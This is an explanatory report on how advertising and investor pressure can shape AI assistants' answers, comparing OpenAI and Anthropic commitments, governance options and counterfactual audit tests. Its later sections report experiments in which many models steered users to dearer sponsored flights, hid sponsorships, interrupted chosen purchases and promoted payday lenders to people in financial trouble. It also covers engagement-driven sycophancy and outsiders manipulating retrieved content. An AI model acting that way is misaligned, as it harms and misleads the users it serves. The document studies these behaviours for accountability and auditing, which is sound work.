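# Holding AI companies to account for commercial influence on their assistants: internal governance, external audit and regulation compared

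## How money can reach an assistant's answers

An AI assistant is a general-purpose AI system, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, that answers questions and acts for a user. People ask assistants which laptop to buy, whether a lease is fair, or what a rash might be. These services are expensive to run and many users pay nothing, so the companies also seek money from advertisers, who want attention and sales, and investors, who want growth. Either group can gain from an answer that is worse for the person who asked. Accountability here means arrangements that let someone find out whether these interests have changed the answers, and that impose consequences on the company if they have.

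Advertiser pressure is the incentive to change answers or placements because a third party pays for attention or sales. Suppose a user asks for a cheap dinner for six, and a meal-kit company pays for every customer the assistant sends it. The most useful answer may be lentil soup, which earns the assistant's owner nothing. Investor pressure is the incentive to change a product because its owners expect growth, usage or profit, and it can exist without advertisers. Suppose another user shares a plan to leave a job and open a café, but the café's income would not cover its rent. If people return more often to an assistant that praises their plans, a company that must show rising usage has a reason to release a version that praises them. A ban on advertisements would address only advertiser pressure.

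### Where the money can act

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as a difference between two probabilities:

$$P(x \mid do(\pi), u, c) - P(x \mid do(\varnothing), u, c)$$

Here x is a product, u stands for the user's preferences, c for the conversation, and π for whatever a commercial interest changed in the system. The "do" notation comes from the statistics of cause and effect and marks a change that someone makes rather than one that is only observed. If an assistant recommends a certain running shoe in 20 of 100 conversations without the commercial change, and in 35 of 100 otherwise identical conversations with it, the influence is 15 percentage points. An advertiser may have paid for those 15 points, the company may be favouring its own product, or an outsider may have manipulated what the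 assistant reads. Qiu and Mei look to disclosure to address paid advertising, antitrust enforcement to address self-preference, and better security to address outside manipulation.

Commercial influence can first enter an assistant's answers during training. Developers train a model on a large body of text and then adjust it, often with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and the model is trained to produce more like those that scored well. The company chooses the text and how answers are scored. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, traces sycophancy, the tendency to affirm what the user already thinks, to this scoring, because raters reward agreement whatever the company's business model. Revenue that depends on attention gives the company a further reason to train for agreement, and over long use this can shift people's preferences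 towards ones that are easier to satisfy. A bias introduced during training isn't confined to a particular sentence in the answer that someone could label as commercial.

Operators, the businesses that run an assistant for its users, can act later and much faster. Before the model produces an answer, software assembles a text that the user does not see, made up of a system prompt with standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, and notes saved from earlier chats. Qiu and Mei observe that anyone who can put a brand association into this material can shape all the answers that follow. Saved notes are the most durable part, since a commercial signal stored there affects later conversations indefinitely at no further cost.

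Many assistants also look things up before answering, and here the influence can work through the choice of sources. Qiu and Mei write the chance that the assistant recommends product x as

$$P(x \mid u, q, s) = \sum_{D} P(x \mid u, D, q)\, P(D \mid q, s)$$

where q is the question, D a set of retrieved documents, and s a scoring rule that takes advertisers' bids into account. The model may summarise D faithfully and the answer will still lean, because payment helped to decide what D contained. Auditors would need the ranking scores to detect this, and outsiders seldom get them. The choice of tools works the same way, only more bluntly. An assistant that books a trip through Expedia and never queries Booking.com has removed one seller's whole stock from view, whereas a search engine that demotes a rival still lists it.

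Outsiders can influence an assistant's answers without paying the company, by changing the web content it draws on. Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), whom Qiu and Mei cite, found that website owners could raise their visibility in generated answers by up to about 40% by adding citations, quotations and statistics. Nestaas and colleagues (2024) made Microsoft's Bing 2.5 times more likely to recommend a target camera by manipulating web content. A skewed answer therefore doesn't prove that the company took money, so an auditor has to examine the system's inputs as well as its answers.

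Product metrics are a less obvious channel. Companies compare candidate versions of a product on measures such as ratings, return visits and sales, which can bias answers even if nobody intends it. If one version keeps users longer because it challenges them less, and retention decides the release, the company will release that version. Making the same choice at twenty releases in a row adds up to a different assistant. Investor pressure can affect answers through these metrics even when the staff choosing between versions have never met an investor.

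The last channel, and the only one in plain view, is the advertisement beside the answer. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) describes how the company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) reports that a custom language model interprets what the user wants across several messages, runs the auction and places the result. OpenAI promises that none of this influences the answers. Even if it keeps that promise, the ads give the company a financial interest in where the conversation goes. Most campaigns now use pay-per-click or outcome-optimised bidding, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), so a chat that moves towards a purchase is worth more to the company than one that ends with advice not to buy.

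Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers, from easiest to hardest to detect. The first is mentioning a product, the only tier that is easy to spot. The second is framing, as when a treadmill manufacturer pays for fitness advice that stresses the value of a good treadmill but never names a brand. The third is steering the user's next action, and the fourth is shaping the user's preferences over many sessions. One answer can combine several of these.

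As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented system that auctioned space inside the generated text, and the major companies kept their ads visibly separate from the answer. The hidden channels are therefore proven to be possible, but they are not documented as paid practices at the big assistants. This is somewhat reassuring, although a lack of public documentation is weak evidence about channels that the public cannot inspect.

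### Who carries advertising in December 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the combination of advertising and AI "uniquely unsettling" in 2024. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) links the company's later decision to run ads to internal documents that projected a loss of $14 billion by the end of 2026. On 9 February 2026, OpenAI began showing ads to logged-in adults in the United States on its free tier and on Go, a cheap subscription. It kept ads off more expensive subscriptions and out of conversations that touched on health, mental health or politics.

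ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly. Ads had reached the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea by 11 August, and on 31 August OpenAI reported more than 40 countries and $1 billion in annualised revenue (the recent pace projected over twelve months). Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate*, gave a total of 63 countries by 24 September. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported 83 countries in October, though this total does not quite match its headline, and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 in late August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) has the latest revenue figures from OpenAI's finance chief, $2 billion annualised before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November. The $3 billion figure may be a seasonal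 peak.

Ad revenue is still a small share of OpenAI's total. Ammon News' *OpenAI’s annualized revenue reportedly hovers at $50B* relays a Wall Street Journal report that total revenue stood at about $50 billion annualised at the end of November, so ads brought in roughly 4% before the holidays and 6% on the Cyber Monday figure. In October, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI expected a $70 billion pace by the end of the year, according to Dina's *OpenAI revenue gap came from ‘OpenAI’s own investors’* (2026). Instead, revenue hardly moved for two months, and the quarter ran nearly 20% below internal projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Ad revenue at least doubled between August and the holidays while total revenue stalled. That makes advertising an obvious place for management to look for growth after missing its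 targets at a company valued at $852 billion. OpenAI had already announced in August that it would explore "more native ways" for businesses to reach consumers inside ChatGPT.

Google, which entered the same market from search, places ads above, below and in some countries within AI Overviews, the generated summaries on its results page. In late October it extended ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, to ten more countries and began showing them on follow-up questions in the United States (Sood, 2026, *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*). The Gemini app will probably carry ads too. Dergarabedian (2026), in *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*, reported on 5 December that Google was preparing ads inside Gemini chats to make up for slower growth in its advertising business. Two days later Horne (2026), in *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat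 context*, described a job listing from Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, for an engineering director to build ads that draw on several messages in a chat. Google later made the job title less explicit but did not change the description.

The best comparison of the other companies is Qiu and Mei's May 2026 survey of official documents. At the time, Microsoft placed ads below the answers of its assistant Copilot, chose them by reading the whole session, and introduced each with a line explaining its connection to the conversation. Meta used people's chats with Meta AI to personalise ads on its other platforms but disclosed no paid placement inside the chats. Anthropic had pledged that Claude would carry no sponsored links, that advertisers would not influence its answers, and that it would not insert product placements nobody had asked for. The pledge removes one source of pressure,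 but Anthropic also has investors, who may be another.

### When the conflict itself is the wrong

Lange, writing in August 2026, argues that a company cannot answer these concerns by pointing out that nobody has shown its users to be worse off, because that reply ignores what the company owes them as a fiduciary. A fiduciary is someone who has undertaken to act in another person's interest and has discretion over things that matter to that person, as a trustee or a lawyer does. Lange argues that developers fit this description because they control how the assistant behaves and what it remembers, users cannot check the training data or the evaluations, and over months users come to rely on the service and tell it more about themselves.

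These facts alone would not create a fiduciary duty, since an employer also has power over an employee's welfare and is not a fiduciary. The duty also requires an undertaking to act for the user. Lange finds this in the design, because an assistant built to give advice is presented as acting for the user and encourages trust on that basis, whatever the terms of service disclaim. A general-purpose assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and stored personal details, shows every sign of such an undertaking, while a tool for single sessions encourages far less reliance.

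A fiduciary's duty of loyalty forbids it to put its own interests, or a third party's, above those of the person it serves. A conflict of interest exists when the party controlling the answer gains from an answer that is worse for the user, and Lange holds that such a conflict breaches loyalty even if no harm follows. The comparison is with a trustee who invests the trust's money in a venture from which she personally profits. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in the basis of her decision. This helps overseers because harm is very hard to prove when an assistant has recommended a slightly worse laptop, while a release document may plainly record that the company chose which version to release based on a retention target.

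Lange treats only some metrics, and only some profits, as disloyal. Feedback that tracks real benefit to the user creates no conflict. Satisfaction ratings are an imperfect proxy for that benefit, so relying on them is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal when the company knows the proxy fails but leaves it alone because correcting it would reduce engagement. Metrics tied to retention or monetisation create a direct conflict of interest. The company must eliminate a conflict if it can. Otherwise it must neutralise the conflict, so that it no longer shapes decisions, and if that fails too it must stop the activity. Neutralising is harder here than in finance. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, but the engagement metric may be the quantity that the developer optimises the assistant for.

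The legal scholars Lina Khan and David Pozen raised the main objection in 2019, against an earlier and broader proposal to treat digital platforms as fiduciaries. In Lange's summary, they argued that the conflict is structural, that nobody could enforce the duty at such a scale, and that the label might crowd out stronger measures. The structural objection is the strongest, because a trustee's side investment is an exception in a job that otherwise serves the beneficiary, whereas a company that earns money from attention faces the conflict repeatedly in its product decisions. Lange replies by confining the duty to long-running relationships with assistants and by offering it as a complement to regulation and competition policy. This answers the objection about crowding out better than the structural one. Lange concedes that neutralising the conflict depends on engineering progress that has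 not yet happened. Without that progress, the duty requires the company to stop the conflicted practice, which few companies will impose on themselves.

### What a working check needs

A duty of this kind has no effect until someone can apply it. That requires a standard precise enough that a company can fail it, access to the relevant evidence, an independent judge who gains nothing from the verdict, and a consequence for failure.

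OpenAI's promise about its ads is a standard of sorts, but it names no penalty. OpenAI reported in March that it saw "no impact on consumer trust metrics", figures it had collected and judged itself. Those metrics cannot detect influence that users don't perceive, because such influence would leave their trust intact. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that, without access to training data and fine-tuning, users cannot audit whether a response favours one product.

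The center proposed three remedies: strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model, regular independent audits, and an explicit ban on paid influence over answers. Each is a different kind of mechanism. Internal governance is the set of rules, roles and ownership arrangements inside a company that limit what its managers may do for revenue. In an external audit, an outside body examines the company and gives a stated opinion on whether it met a standard. Regulation puts the standard into law and lets a public authority or court enforce it.

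| | Standard | Way to see | Judge | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal governance | The company's own rules and stated purpose | Potentially everything: code, data, messages | The board, or staff outside the revenue teams | A blocked launch, a lost bonus, dismissal |
| External audit | Audit criteria, the specific requirements the auditor applies | Whatever the contract or the law opens | An outside body, often one that the company pays | A bad opinion, which hurts only if someone acts on it |
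| Regulation | A statute or binding rule | Legal demands for documents, complaints, insiders | An agency or a court | Fines, orders, bans |

The main weakness of internal governance is that the people who judge the company's conduct also work for it. External auditors are more independent, but a firm that wants its contract renewed may go easy on its client. This is one form of capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the party it oversees, and regulators are open to it too. Regulators can impose the heaviest penalties, but they often know the least about how a particular answer was produced, and much of the evidence they would need is inside the company.

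## Writing a commitment that can be checked

A promise works as a standard only if someone can say in advance what evidence would prove it false. On 16 January 2026, about three weeks before the first ads ran in ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) set out five principles. The central promise, answer independence, begins, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." In Qiu and Mei's formula, this means the difference is zero for every commercial change anyone could make to the system. Nobody can check that directly, because the promise does not name the changes.

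It becomes easier to check when split into narrower claims, each with its own evidence:

- The model receives no information about advertisers or their ads while it writes an answer. One logged input containing a bid or a list of paying brands would prove this false.
- Ad revenue plays no part in the reward that trains the model. The evidence is the code that computes the reward, together with the instructions to the people who rate answers.
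- No decision to launch a model or feature turns on ad income. A launch memo that weighed forecast ad sales would prove this false.
- A system separate from the model chooses the ads. Engineers could examine how the two connect and what passes between them.

An auditor could later turn these claims into audit criteria. OpenAI has published something relevant to each, but it has committed to some far more firmly than to others.

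### What OpenAI's published text covers

OpenAI is clearest about choosing ads separately from answers. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter the model's responses. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes some of the engineering. The ad system turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (numerical representations of the context) and uses them to look up possible ads. A language model trained for the purpose also reads the chat and suggests ads. Because all this runs separately from the reply, an outage in the ad system does not delay the answer.

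The separation works in only one direction, because the ad system reads the conversation, including ChatGPT's own replies if the user has personalised ads switched on. Those replies can therefore affect which ad appears and how much OpenAI earns from it. If ad revenue were part of the training reward, the model could learn to write answers that increase it, even with the two systems fully separate.

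OpenAI also largely keeps advertiser information out of the model's input. By default, ChatGPT cannot see the ads on the user's screen. The exception is a menu option called "Ask ChatGPT", which shares an ad with the model so the user can ask about it. If the user allows ChatGPT to refer to past chats, it can draw on that conversation later, so the advertiser's wording may reach the model again in other chats. Purchase data is another gap. PPC Land (2026) reported that OpenAI's privacy policy of 30 April was the first to state explicitly that the company receives this data from advertisers. OpenAI promises to keep actions such as viewing or clicking an ad out of ChatGPT's memory, and it could extend that promise to purchases.

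The Model Spec, a different document in which OpenAI describes how its models should behave, covers system messages, the standing instructions that users do not see. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits OpenAI never to use these messages in ChatGPT to "intentionally compromise objectivity". The word "intentionally" makes this commitment harder to enforce, because an auditor who found an instruction favouring one airline would also have to show that somebody meant it to bias the answers.

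The most relevant rule on training is "No other objectives" in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). It forbids the model to pursue revenue or upselling for OpenAI, and neither users, developers nor OpenAI's own system messages can override it. In the example given, a user on the free plan who is short of money asks about upgrading. The right answer compares the plans and adds that the free one may be enough, while the wrong one urges the user to upgrade. Anyone can test a model on cases like this. But the rule governs the model's aims, so OpenAI could follow it fully without publishing what goes into the training reward.

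In March 2026 OpenAI restated the same rule as commitments about its "intentions" to optimise responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This is weaker than the January principles, in which the company said without qualification that it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT. The new wording also requires someone to decide which time was beneficial. OpenAI acknowledges that training can inadvertently teach behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, so a skewed answer would not by itself show that the company had broken its commitment. A firmer commitment would list every signal used in the reward and exclude ad clicks, ad revenue, purchases and retention.

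OpenAI has committed to almost nothing specific about how it makes launch decisions. In January it said that it prioritises user trust and user experience over revenue, but it did not say who applies that priority or what evidence they must look at. PPC Land reported an internal target of $2.4 billion in ad revenue for 2026. People who have to meet that target have a reason to consider ad income when they make launch decisions, though the target doesn't show that ad income decided any launch. OpenAI could make its claim about priorities checkable by recording which figures the decision-makers saw before each launch.

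The word "ads" narrows the promise further. Affiliate and commerce arrangements can also shape recommendations, and users notice them less easily than a separate ad, as Snyder points out in *Advertising in AI Chatbots*, a paper for the advertising industry body NAI. A company that took a commission on sales made through its assistant could favour the shops that paid most and still say that no ad had influenced the answer. The wording "no payment from a third party" would cover these commissions too. The promise is also limited to ChatGPT and does not cover every product built on OpenAI's models. In one *Model Spec* example, a shop's assistant correctly follows an instruction to steer customers away from competitors and towards the shop's own goods.

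Outsiders can already check the part of the principle that says ads are "always separate and clearly labeled", because users can see the ads. In May 2026 Snyder took screenshots of a Volkswagen ad and a Hilton ad. Both had a sponsored label and were separate from the answer, but the Hilton ad lacked the link explaining ads and personalisation.

### Anthropic's ad-free pledge

Anthropic made a simpler promise on 4 February 2026. Its *Claude is a space to think* says that Claude "will remain ad-free", then makes commitments on sponsored links, advertisers' influence and unrequested product placements.

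A single screenshot could disprove the undertaking on sponsored links. The other two concern hidden influence, and a user who sees Claude recommend a mattress can't tell whether anyone paid for the recommendation. These two are still easier to audit than OpenAI's promise. An auditor of OpenAI has to establish that a large ad business never influences the answers, whereas Anthropic should have no ad business, and one contract for paid placement would show a breach. The pledge still appeared to hold in October, when Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, found no advertising model in the company's filing for its stock market listing.

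The pledge is less complete on other kinds of revenue. Anthropic wants Claude to handle purchases and bookings from start to finish, provided the user and not an advertiser initiates them, but it does not rule out taking a fee from the seller. If two hotel chains paid Anthropic different commissions, the company would have a conflict of interest even when a user had asked Claude to book the room. The pledge also refers to "our users", which leaves unclear whether another company could put ads in a product built on Claude.

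Investor pressure is also largely outside the pledge. Anthropic argues that even clearly separate ads would give it a reason to optimise for how long people use Claude and how often they return, even though the most useful conversation may be short. That is a good argument against ads, but a company that sells subscriptions also gains when customers keep coming back, and the pledge does not rule out optimising for this. OpenAI's January statement on time spent goes further than the pledge.

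Anthropic promises to be "transparent about our reasons" if it needs to "revisit this approach". This commits it to explaining a change, but not to giving advance notice or getting anyone else's consent. The sentence ends a paragraph on cheaper subscriptions and wider access, so "this approach" could mean the whole ad-free policy or only the way Anthropic pays for free use. The broader reading is more natural, and under it Anthropic could introduce ads tomorrow without breaking its promise, as long as it published an honest explanation.

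### How one rule changed in nine months

OpenAI can freely amend its commitment on where ads may appear, and it has done so since launch. In its launch post, OpenAI ruled out ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". The changelog in OpenAI's *Ad policies* dates most of the later changes. The June entry below comes from two outside readings of the policy, by Snyder and by Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*.

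| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| 9 February | Launch post rules out ads near sensitive or regulated topics during the test |
| March (v1.0) | OpenAI first publishes its ad policies |
| April (v1.1) | OpenAI stops excluding ads by default where users seek medical, legal or financial advice, but keeps them out of sensitive conversations |
| May (v1.2) | New section explains how OpenAI reviews ads |
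| By 9 June | Policy lists personal health conversations as off limits, and lets OpenAI approve finance, health and legal advertisers case by case |
| July (v1.3) | OpenAI clarifies which health and finance categories are eligible, and in which markets |
| August (v1.4, v1.5) | OpenAI clarifies its rules on housing and job ads, then permits ads for legal services in the United States |
| September (v1.6) | OpenAI clarifies its right to decline ads that conflict with its principles, business interests or competitive position |
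| 20 November (v1.7) | OpenAI gives more detail on excluded conversations and on advertisers' obligations |

The April change allowed ads in certain conversations, so an ad for a bank or a grocer might now appear beside a general question about money. The later changes determined which regulated businesses could advertise at all. On 12 August, Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* reported that the policy still barred ads for legal services, but OpenAI permitted them before the end of the month.

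Under the November text, OpenAI still does not place ads in conversations about significant mental distress or about a sensitive health condition of the user, a relative or a close friend. It also keeps ads out of conversations about grief, loneliness, coercion, urgent legal jeopardy, serious financial hardship and political advocacy. Approved health advertisers in the United States may advertise dental care, insurance or medical tests, but not experimental treatments or high-risk procedures, and OpenAI generally prohibits health ads elsewhere. Debt settlement and credit repair firms cannot advertise.

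OpenAI described the April change as a more precise approach. A spokesperson, Taya Christianson, told Marketing Brew that the company was not widely placing ads in medical, legal or financial conversations, but might do so where they made sense in context. The examples were ads beside general questions about diet or exercise, and ads for budgeting tools in response to broad questions about money. This is a reasonable case for narrowing a blanket ban, since an ad for a budgeting app beside a question about budgeting seems fairly harmless. OpenAI also did not strictly break a promise, because it had limited the February rule to the test period and said that it would expand as its safeguards matured.

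The revision made the rule harder to check. An outsider could test a ban on health topics by asking a list of health questions and counting the ads. SE Ranking, a company that sells ad-tracking software, ran a similar test on 23 July with 50,006 commercial prompts in the United States. Search Engine Journal reported that ads appeared on 28.69% of the healthcare prompts, slightly more than the 25.94% across all categories. That would have looked like a widespread breach under the February wording, but it proves little under the new wording. The prompts were commercial and SE Ranking did not publish them, so nobody can tell whether any of them resembled a personal health conversation.

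Whether the commitment can be checked now depends mainly on how OpenAI defines the excluded conversations. In June Snyder criticised loose terms in the policy such as "emotionally reliant contexts" and "sensitive user journeys". The November text is more precise, and describes emotional dependence, for instance, as including exclusive attachment to ChatGPT or letting it displace human support. But OpenAI adds that a passing reference to a sensitive matter does not necessarily exclude a conversation, which leaves borderline cases to its own systems.

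Advertisers have an interest in which ads are allowed. Holly Dunn of the advertising agency Havas told Marketing Brew that the agency had been "pushing" OpenAI to accept pharmaceutical brands and expected the company to do so eventually.

### What would make a commitment hold

Anyone judging a commitment needs to know what it said on a given date. OpenAI's changelog gives the month and a short summary of each revision but not the earlier text, so Marketing Brew had to compare versions using a copy from 29 April in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. It found two changes that the changelog entries for April and May do not mention: case-by-case approval of regulated advertisers and the exclusion of personal health conversations. The first loosened the rules and the second tightened them, so the changelog did not omit only unfavourable changes. OpenAI also updated its February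 launch post on 11 August to announce new countries but left the old sentence about regulated topics in place. The company keeps better records for the *Model Spec*, which it has open-sourced and publishes in dated versions.

Advance notice would let users leave or object before a weaker rule applied to them. OpenAI already gives notice when doing so serves its business. On 7 May, for example, it announced the expansion to five more countries that it completed by 11 August. Its ad policies do not provide for advance notice of rule changes and include only a warning that the list of permitted categories may change.

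A commitment also needs a named owner who must confirm that it is true and answer for it if it is not. The ad policies name nobody. The January principles appear under the name of Fidji Simo, an OpenAI executive who, according to the newsletter Sources, was then responsible for both ChatGPT and its ads. An owner who is also responsible for ad revenue has a conflict of interest. Changes to the *Model Spec* need approval from what OpenAI calls "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders". That requirement makes it harder for one executive to rewrite the rules, but it leaves no single person to hold responsible.

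The hardest requirement is a lock, a rule about who must agree before the company can weaken its promise. OpenAI wrote in February that the independence of ChatGPT's answers "will always remain true". PPC Land reported that Altman, replying that month to Anthropic commercials that mocked ads in chatbots, wrote that OpenAI "would obviously never" run ads the way they showed. Neither statement binds OpenAI's present or future managers. A lock could require a board vote or an outside body's consent.

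The objection to a lock is that rules need revision, and a company that cannot revise them easily will write vaguer ones. A lock that works in one direction avoids most of this difficulty. OpenAI could then have added personal health conversations to its exclusions overnight, while the April change would have required notice, a published reason and the agreement of someone outside the ads business. Applied to answer independence, such a clause might read:

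> No payment, bid, brand list or other data from the ads business enters the training reward, the launch criteria or the input of the model that writes ChatGPT's answers. The only exception is an ad that a user chooses to share, which the model may use only in that conversation. A named officer with no revenue target certifies this every quarter. Any change that weakens this clause requires the consent of an independent body and takes effect 60 days after publication. All earlier versions stay online.

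## Testing whether payment changes the answers

A clause like this forbids certain inputs, but an overseer also needs to know whether payment changed the answers. The most direct check is a counterfactual test, which compares an assistant's answers with and without a paid interest while keeping everything else the same. Each test estimates the difference that Qiu and Mei defined, for one commercial change.

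### How to run the test

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether sponsorship changes which coffee machine an assistant recommends. The test has six steps:

1. Write requests that real users might make, such as a question about the best machine for a small office, and use each of them in both arms of the test.
2. Vary only the sponsor. In one arm the assistant's hidden instructions name a sponsor, and in the other they don't. The model version, the saved notes and the list of machines stay the same.
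3. Draw the sponsor at random for each request. If the auditor always chose the best-known brand, its popularity could pass for an effect of payment.
4. Define harm to the user before looking at any answers, for example as a recommendation that costs at least 20% more for the same features.
5. Repeat each request many times, because a model can answer the same question differently on each attempt, and shuffle the order of the machines each time.
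6. Compare how often the assistant recommends the sponsored machine in the two arms, and how often it does the user harm.

The shuffling matters because models tend to favour products in certain positions. Columbia Business School describes tests of shopping agents in which GPT-4.1 favoured products on the left of a page, Claude Sonnet 4 those in the centre and Gemini 2.5 Flash those on the right. Wadi and Ma (2026) ran 7,000 sessions with five models and found that the models were least likely to inspect listings in the middle. If the sponsored machine always came first, an auditor couldn't separate the effect of payment from the effect of position.

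Under the definition of harm, sponsorship can change recommendations without harming the user. If it moves them between two equally good machines at the same price, the company has broken a promise of answer independence, but the user has lost nothing. The user is harmed if sponsorship moves recommendations towards a more expensive machine with no advantage, because they pay more than they needed to.

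### Twenty-three models and a flight to Mumbai

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 models act as the assistant of a flight-booking site. Each model received a hidden instruction that the site had a sponsorship agreement with three airlines, drawn at random. A user asked for help getting to Mumbai, and the model saw two flights on comparable schedules, a sponsored one for $1,200 to $1,500 and another for $500 to $700. Wu and colleagues ran 100 trials for each combination of model, user wealth and reasoning setting (whether the model worked through the problem before answering). Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) later reused the prompts word for word and describe them in detail in *Just Ask for a Table*.

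Averaged over those conditions, 18 of the 23 models recommended the more expensive sponsored flight more than half the time. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. The price gap serves as the benchmark because a disinterested adviser would have little reason to pick the more expensive of two similar flights. Adding trials with no sponsor would show how much of each rate the sponsorship instruction caused.

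The experiments covered seven kinds of conflict between the user and the company:

| Conflict | Situation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dearer product | User asks for a flight | More than half the time in 18 of 23 models, averaged over all conditions |
| Interrupted purchase | User asks to book a particular unsponsored flight | GPT-5.1 brought up the sponsored one in 94% of trials with reasoning and a poorer user, and in 88% averaged over all conditions |
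| Slanted description | Same request, where the model mentions the sponsored flight | Grok 4.1 Fast described the sponsored flight more favourably in 93–97% of cases, Claude 4.5 Opus in 0–4% |
| Concealed price | Same | 21% averaged across models; Qwen 3 Next 24% averaged over all conditions |
| Concealed sponsorship | Same | 65% averaged across models; GPT-5.1 81–99% depending on the condition |
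| Unneeded service | User asks for help with a maths problem the model can solve | Grok 4.1 Fast promoted a paid study service in 47% of responses, Claude 4.5 Opus in 25%, GPT-5.1 in none |
| Harmful product | User in financial trouble asks for advice, and the sponsors are payday lenders | Claude 4.5 Opus promoted them in 0–1% of responses, every other model tested in more than 60% |

The models ranked differently on different tests, so no single score could summarise the results. Claude 4.5 Opus did best on loans and on the choice of flight, but concealed the sponsorship in 95–100% of the cases where it mentioned a sponsored flight. Grok 4.1 Fast, which promoted flights the most, concealed it in only 35–38%. GPT-5.1 did not promote the study services but promoted both flights and loans. An auditor who tested only one kind of conflict could pass a model that fails badly on another. The paper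 gives two rates for how often Claude 4.5 Opus interrupted poorer users, 28% in the text and 56% in a table, so that figure is unreliable.

Wu and colleagues found no false statements about the cost, duration or stopovers of any flight. Checking the facts in each answer would have caught none of this behaviour, which lay in what the models chose, stressed and left out. The loan result is the most troubling because the instruction was to promote the lenders only when "necessary for the user's benefit", so the models could have followed it without ever mentioning a lender.

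### Richer users, dearer flights

Some simulated users mentioned jobs and circumstances that suggested wealth, while others mentioned ones that suggested hardship. Only 8 of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight to poorer users more than half the time. Gemini 3 Pro never recommended it to them but did so 37% of the time across all users, which implies a rate of about 74% for richer users. Reasoning widened the gap, raising the rate for richer users by an average of 17.5 percentage points. The rate for poorer users fell by 9 points, which was within the margin of error.

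To separate wealth from commission, Wu and colleagues stated both as numbers and fitted a formula for the chance that a model recommends the sponsored flight:

$$P(\text{sponsored}) = \sigma\left(\alpha + \beta\,\frac{c_n - c_s}{w} + \gamma\, r\, c_s\right)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The prices of the sponsored and unsponsored flights are c<sub>s</sub> and c<sub>n</sub>, w is the user's wealth, and r is the share of the price that the site earns. The larger β is, the more the model's recommendation depends on how much the extra cost matters to this user. The larger γ is, the more it depends on the site's commission. α is the model's tendency to recommend the sponsored flight regardless of the other numbers.

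Most models had a high α and responded clearly to the user's wealth, but weakly and inconsistently to commission. Maier and colleagues give the example of GPT-3.5, whose sponsored rate rose by about 80 points when the user's wealth was raised from $500 to $200,000, but changed by only a few points when the commission was raised from 1% to 20%. An auditor who varied the commission but always named a sponsor would miss most of the effect, because it comes from mentioning a sponsor at all.

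A model can reasonably give less weight to a price difference when the user is rich, but that does not explain why it would recommend the more expensive flight at all. The models also recommended the sponsored flight to poor users, on average in 21% of trials when the user could afford only the cheaper ticket and in 32% when the user could afford neither.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding an instruction to act only in the customer's interest. This helped with many models, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini still often recommended the sponsored flight in more than 90% of trials. An operator that adds such an instruction to its system prompt would have to test whether it works.

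### What the replication changed

Maier and colleagues repeated the experiments in May 2026 with ten open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and two OpenAI models from the original list. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight in 47% of trials on average, ranging from 17% to 81%. The OpenAI models recommended it in 53%. All ten open-weight models recommended it more often to richer users, though the difference was statistically significant for only three.

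The loan result also held up. The OpenAI models promoted payday lenders in 200 of 200 trials and the open models in 958 of 1,000. These counts came from a keyword search, which would also include replies that warned against a lender. Maier and colleagues estimated this error at below 2% after reading 30 replies. Thirty is too few to establish that, but even a much larger error would leave the rates very high.

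Two of the comparisons with the original are less solid. GPT-4o chose the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, well below what the original figures imply, perhaps because OpenAI had changed the model it offered under that name. For GPT-3.5, Maier and colleagues report that their α of 0.81 closely matches the original 0.86. But their 0.81 is a number inside σ, while the original 0.86 seems to be a probability, so the match may be a coincidence.

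The replication's most useful lesson for auditors is that results can depend heavily on how replies are graded. Both teams used a language model to judge what each reply had recommended. In the replicators' first attempt, written from the paper's description alone, the grader ran out of space before giving its verdicts, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7%. Another mistake let the grader read the model's private reasoning, where the sponsor's name appeared, so concealment of sponsorship seemed almost to vanish. After the replicators fixed these errors, the sponsored rate for the same replies was still 47%, 65% or 71%, depending on which of three graders they used. The graders disagreed even more about concealed sponsorship, which one found in 5% of replies and the other two in about a third. The original figures for concealment are therefore much less certain than those for the choice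 of flight. An auditor should keep every reply, publish the grading code and have people grade a sample.

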